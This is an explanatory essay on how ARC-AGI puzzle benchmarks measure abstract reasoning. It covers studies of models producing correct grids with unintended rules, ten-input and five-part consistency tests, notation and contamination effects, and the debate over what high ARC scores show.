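If the software allows only grid tokens from the start, a reasoning model has to answer without reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B solved about 2% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks that way. The constraint therefore has to begin after the reasoning ends. A tester can also reserve part of the token limit for the answer and force the model to begin its grid when only that part remains. About 2,000 tokens, or 2% of a limit of 100,000, would be enough for the largest ARC grid.

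If the software cuts off a model's reasoning at a time limit and makes it answer, the model always returns something. Sometimes it has already found the rule. Otherwise it guesses, and a guess almost never matches every cell, so the score hardly changes. But the valid-output rate rises to 100% and is no longer informative. A model that would previously have stopped without an answer now appears to have finished and chosen a wrong rule, unless the tester also records how often the software cut its reasoning short.

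## Whether a correct grid means the rule was found

A test is valid if its score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. ARC is meant to test whether a solver can find a rule from a few examples, but the score depends only on whether the output grid is correct. A solver can produce the correct grid using a rule that the puzzle's designer did not intend.

Here is a small version of a puzzle from ConceptARC, the collection of easy ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept:

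```
Demonstration 1    2 5 8  ->  5
Demonstration 2    1 4 6  ->  4
Test input         3 7 9  ->  ?
```

The intended rule is to output the middle cell, which gives 7. "Output the second-smallest number" fits both demonstrations and also gives 7, so either rule earns full marks. On the input `7 2 5`, however, the intended rule gives 2 and the other gives 5. A person who sees colours is unlikely to think of ranking them, but Claude Sonnet 4, which received digits, got the real puzzle right with a rule of this kind.

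### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 ConceptARC puzzles and asked for the output grid and a rule in words. Members of the team then classed each rule as intended if it captured the designers' idea, unintended if it reproduced the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it failed on the demonstrations. When four judges independently classed the same 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed on an average of 85% of them.

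The human data came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures, drew the output and wrote down their rule. The table shows the results when the models could run Python. Figures are percentages, and the rest are rules that the judges could not classify.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Correct grid, intended rule | Correct grid, unintended rule | Correct grid, incorrect rule | Wrong grid, intended rule |
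|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 29.6 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| People, images | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | — |

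The three middle columns are shares of the correct grids, and the last column is a share of the wrong ones. With text input, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did on their first attempt. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The human figure is uncertain because the judges could not classify the rules for 19% of people's correct grids, where the rule was missing or unclear. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The earlier study also collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong.

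A solver's rules can be scored over all the puzzles, whether or not the grid was right. For o3 with text, the share of puzzles with an intended rule is

> 75.6% × 72.7% + 24.4% × 9.4% ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives 57% for Claude and 46% for Gemini. So o3 solved 20 percentage points more of the puzzles than Claude but found the intended rule equally often. Its lead came from unintended rules that happened to work and from carrying out its rules more reliably. People found the intended rule at least 54% of the time, and probably much more often, since some who drew a wrong grid or wrote an unclear rule must have had the right idea.

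Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about what is above and below, o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the larger number, because the larger number happened to mark the right object in the demonstrations. Others used a rough proxy. In a puzzle about which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. A covered shape has cells missing, so the rule works unless a sparse shape lies on top. Among the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations in this group of puzzles, 71% were unintended, the highest share for any concept.

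These judgements depend on the rule a model states, which may not describe how it found the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule would produce the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases. That makes the rule a reasonable guide, though it doesn't prove that the model used it. The rules also vary from run to run. When the team ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall share of each verdict hardly changed, but only about 55% of the puzzles got the same verdict on the rule every time.

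Chollet designed the puzzles so that colours are only labels. A rule that ranks colours by their digits can produce the right grid, but it stops working when someone swaps the colours, so it shows less of the ability that ARC is meant to test. Such an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake, because the model receives the colours as digits, which have an order, and no instruction to ignore that order.

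### Pictures and misformatted answers

When the models saw the puzzles as images instead of digits, their grid accuracy fell sharply, but the share of puzzles for which they found the intended rule fell less. With images, o3 found the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29.2%, compared with 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. Grid accuracy therefore underestimated all three models' ability to find the rule from images, whereas with text it overestimated that ability for o3 and Gemini.

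The models mostly failed at reading the images. They often got the grid's dimensions wrong, shifted objects slightly or mapped a colour to the wrong digit. The team found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. At the same reasoning setting, o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles without Python and 29.2% with Python, which let it analyse the picture using image-processing software.

The models might also have lost points only because of formatting. The main scores count an answer as wrong if it is not in the requested format, so Beger and colleagues checked the misformatted grids by hand and accepted those whose contents were right. Most scores rose by less than five points, and several did not change. The largest exception was Claude without Python, which rose from 60.2% to 72.5% with text and overtook Gemini, which stayed at 66.0%. Formatting therefore explains little of the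 gap between text and images, but it can change which of two models ranks higher.

### One test input or ten

Most ARC tasks have only one test input, so a solver with a partly right rule has a good chance of passing. Suppose a rule gives the correct grid for some proportion of the inputs that the intended rule covers. The table gives the chance of getting every test input right, if the inputs are independent:

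| Rule works on | One test input | Two test inputs | Ten test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% of inputs | 33% | 11% | 0.002% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

The "second-smallest" rule belongs in the first row, because when three different digits are in random order, the one in the middle position is the second-smallest a third of the time. The rule will therefore pass a single test input one time in three, but it will almost certainly fail at least one of ten.

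Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a test with ten inputs per task. Their software assembles each task from a layout that places the objects, a selector that picks some of them, and an action that changes the selected ones. For example, a task about inside and outside combines a layout of a hollow rectangle and scattered markers, the selector "objects inside the rectangle" and the action "turn green". The team generated 100 tasks with three demonstrations apiece for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

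The best of the eight open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93.21% of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17%. If each task had only one of these inputs, picked at random, the model would on average pass 63.48% of the tasks. The share of those passes that came from tasks where it could solve all ten would be

> 23.17% ÷ 63.48% ≈ 36.5%

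Nearly two-thirds of the model's passes would therefore come from tasks where it fails on at least one other input. If it had been equally likely to solve every input, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks (0.6348¹⁰). If it had solved either all ten inputs or none in each task, the figure would have been 63%. The actual figure, 23%, is between the two, so the model probably mastered some rules and was unreliable on many others.

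Requiring all ten inputs to be solved is a harsh standard, however. A model that found every rule but miswrote one grid in ten on average would meet it in only 35% of the tasks. The result shows that Qwen3.5-27B was inconsistent, which could come from partial rules or from mistakes in applying correct ones. The team left out closed commercial models so that others could reproduce the results, and the leading closed models would probably do better.

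One experiment suggests that small networks, at least, can learn rules that work for only some inputs. Researchers trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on the tasks' own demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, it solved 17.59% of the test inputs, and it solved all ten of a task's test inputs in 2% of tasks. With 24 demonstrations, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. The test inputs were the same in both cases, so the network could produce the correct grids once it had enough demonstrations to exclude the partly correct rules.

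Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after the last demonstration in each task. They tested whether two tasks with the same action, such as recolouring or moving, produced more similar activity than two tasks with different actions. In the middle layers they did in up to 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. Restricting the comparison to tasks that looked alike lowered the peak only to 71.6%. So the model represents something like "recolour" or "move" across quite different puzzles. It is unknown whether the model relies on this representation when it answers, because the researchers did not alter the activity to see if the answers changed.

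Earlier models were much less consistent. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the 400 original training tasks five times, and it solved 83 at least once. They used RE-ARC, Hodel's collection of generators, to make 100 new test inputs for each of the 83. GPT-4o got fewer than 10% of the new inputs right on 57.8% of these tasks. It reached 60% on only eight, all of them simple operations such as mirroring or copying part of a grid. For 35 of the 83 tasks, following its explanation could not have produced the correct grid.

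Part of that collapse comes from the method. Counting a task as solved after one success in five tries includes lucky successes, which a retest will not repeat. RE-ARC also varies the puzzles more widely than the originals, so GPT-4o may have had a sound rule for the original puzzle that did not cover Hodel's broader version. The faulty explanations are harder to attribute to the method. In the later study, only 6.3% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that failed on the demonstrations, so reasoning models seem to have become much better at stating correct rules, although the tasks and the judges were different.

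### Using the rule in other ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than transform one new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, turned this idea into a test with the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. After seeing a task's demonstrations, a model has to do five things, each in a separate conversation:

- write a Python program for the rule, which must work on hundreds of examples
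- judge whether each of five new pairs follows the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it

On the ordinary ARC question, which asks for the output grid, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89%. The share of tasks on which a model passed all five of the new tests was 25 to 52 points lower than its ordinary score. The ranking also changed: Claude beat the open model Kimi K2.5 by 24 points on output grids, but both passed all five tests on about 38% of tasks. Gemini's grid accuracy was close to Claude's, but its score on the five tests together was 20.6 points higher.

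Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, because a model that passes each test 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. The tests are also strict. To pass the second, for example, a model has to judge all five pairs correctly. Nobody gave the five tests to people, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. A person who can solve a puzzle by eye may well be unable to write a program for it.

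Beger, Yi and Mitchell regard the models' inconsistency as stronger evidence. They took cases where a model had written a correct program for a rule but got one of the other tests wrong, and checked whether the wrong answer agreed with the program. It did only 21.1% of the time. This low rate is less informative than it seems, because a correct program and a wrong answer nearly always disagree. The study still shows that a model can write a rule correctly and misapply it in another conversation, though the models may have seen public versions of the tasks in training.

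The team also wrote 50 new tasks, which they estimated to be between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. Each model passed all five tests on only 1% to 8% of them. Scores may have fallen partly because practising on the public tasks gives a model no advantage on new ones. But the new tasks were also harder, and the team kept a task if just one of two or three colleagues could solve it. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, so they would probably do better with more time.

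### What the colour code shows about training

The organisers at ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 Deep Think had used ARC's number-to-colour code in its reasoning without being told it. They concluded that commercial models were overfitting to ARC in a new way, but said they could not tell whether companies had done this on purpose or how much it had raised the scores.

Knowing the colour code doesn't show that a model practised ARC tasks, because it could have learned the code from the many public web pages that include it, such as papers and code that display the puzzles. It does show that Gemini recognised the format, which could at least tell a model what kind of rule to expect. There is more direct evidence of training for two other models. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the o3 preview on public ARC tasks, and according to Beger, Yi and Mitchell, Claude Opus 4.6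 was reportedly trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training data.

Changing the notation can test whether such practice matters. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1, and gave GPT-5.2 the same public evaluation tasks in both notations. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79.0% with digits to 65.2% with symbols on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

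They attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks in their usual notation. That is plausible, but models are also trained on far more grids of digits than grids of punctuation in ordinary code and data, and the tokeniser may cut a row of symbols into awkward pieces. A fairer test would shuffle the digits, so that 3 no longer meant green but the text looked as familiar. Even so, the change of notation lowered GPT-5.2's score on the easier set by about a sixth, and a person looking at coloured squares would not notice that change.

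ConceptARC may have the same problem, because it has been public since 2023. The eight open models averaged 54.39% on the original puzzles and 31.18% on the new ones that Mondorf and colleagues generated. The gap could also arise because the generated puzzles are harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the model has to draw the count as stripes over the input, which is an unusual way to show a number. The models rank in a similar order on both sets, so contamination has at least not helped one model much more than another.

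Chollet and colleagues see the colour code as a symptom of reasoning models' broader dependence on their training data. They argue that these models can reliably automate a kind of task if their training data covers its domain well and something can check the answers. ARC's demonstrations provide the check, so on this view progress on the puzzles depends mainly on how well the training data covers them. They believe people's ability to reason is not tied to their knowledge in the same way.

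The argument explains why companies made fast progress in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. But it is hard to test, because nobody can measure how well a model's training covered a domain except by inferring it from the scores that coverage is supposed to explain. The argument's claim about people also comes without evidence. People solving ARC rely on knowledge about objects, counting and shapes, which is why Chollet listed those priors.

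### What hidden tasks prevent

The official scores come from tasks that were never published, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but these hidden tasks can closely resemble public ones. The ARC-AGI-2 organisers made their sets similar so that a score on one would predict a score on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could exploit this similarity. A model invents new tasks in the style of the public ones, solves them and keeps the solutions that pass a check. The company then trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process, perhaps millions of times.

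Li and colleagues suspected that about a hundred hand-written puzzles contained most of the concepts ARC uses. A hundred concepts can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. As a rough estimate, a million generated tasks, spread evenly, would include each pair about 200 times or each group of three about six times. A hidden task that combined two or three of the concepts would still be new, but a model trained on the generated tasks would have practised something similar.

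Training on generated tasks does not always help. Nguyen and Trinh found that training on synthetic puzzles did not improve a model's results on real ARC tasks. The generated puzzles have to closely resemble the hidden ones, and companies with far more resources are more likely to achieve that. The organisers concluded that private tasks should differ in kind from anything public, and they tried to do this with the games of ARC-AGI-3.

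### What high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 show

The best commercial models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal reports that four contest teams passed 85% on the private tasks. People who accept these scores still disagree about what they mean.

Chollet and his co-organisers think the scores record a real advance, though one that falls short of general intelligence. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues concluded from the 2024 contest that progress on ARC needed more than larger models. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the same argument in 2026, reasoning that because models that answer without reasoning still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, the high scores must come from an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier models lacked. But the organisers also believe that heavy practice on similar puzzles has reduced how much a model needs to adapt. Chollet's test for general intelligence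 is whether people can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, so solving one set of puzzles only leads to a search for the next. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the best models scored below 1% at its launch in March 2026, and ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in September.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3 did not show intelligence. ARC limits the computing power a contest entry can use during the test, but the score does not account for earlier training, including training on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. A solver can also try huge numbers of candidate answers and check them against the demonstrations. On this view, a high score measures skill at one kind of puzzle, which a system can gain through practice and computation. A new private set would remove some of these faults, but developers could still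 use this approach on puzzles in the same format.

This criticism uses Chollet's own definition of intelligence, which discounts skill that comes from practice. It is strongest against systems that combined heavy training on synthetic puzzles with brute-force search. It is weaker against a model that solves a hidden task with a few cents' worth of reasoning, since the model is unlikely to have tried thousands of answers on that budget, though it may still have practised extensively beforehand.

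Beger, Mitchell and their co-authors raise a different objection, which would apply even to a model that had never seen ARC. *PotARCin* concludes that ARC-AGI-1 should not count as fully solved, because models that produce the right grid often can't use the rule in other ways. Beger and colleagues think models need to form abstractions that people would recognise, because these carry over to new situations and people can understand them when a model explains itself. They accept that unfamiliar patterns can be useful elsewhere, for example in the study of protein sequences.

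The evidence that correct grids overstate understanding is convincing for the models tested, because three independent kinds of test support it, using stated rules, repeated inputs and other uses of the rule. It is less clear how far the claim applies to the models that now score above 95%. The rule judgements cover models from 2025, the ten-input test used only open models, and the five-part test mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Rules that gave the right grid only 60% of the time would fail two tasks in five, so most of the rules behind a 95.8% score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks must work on nearly all the inputs that the designers chose. They could still be rules that no person would think of, and that would fail on other inputs.
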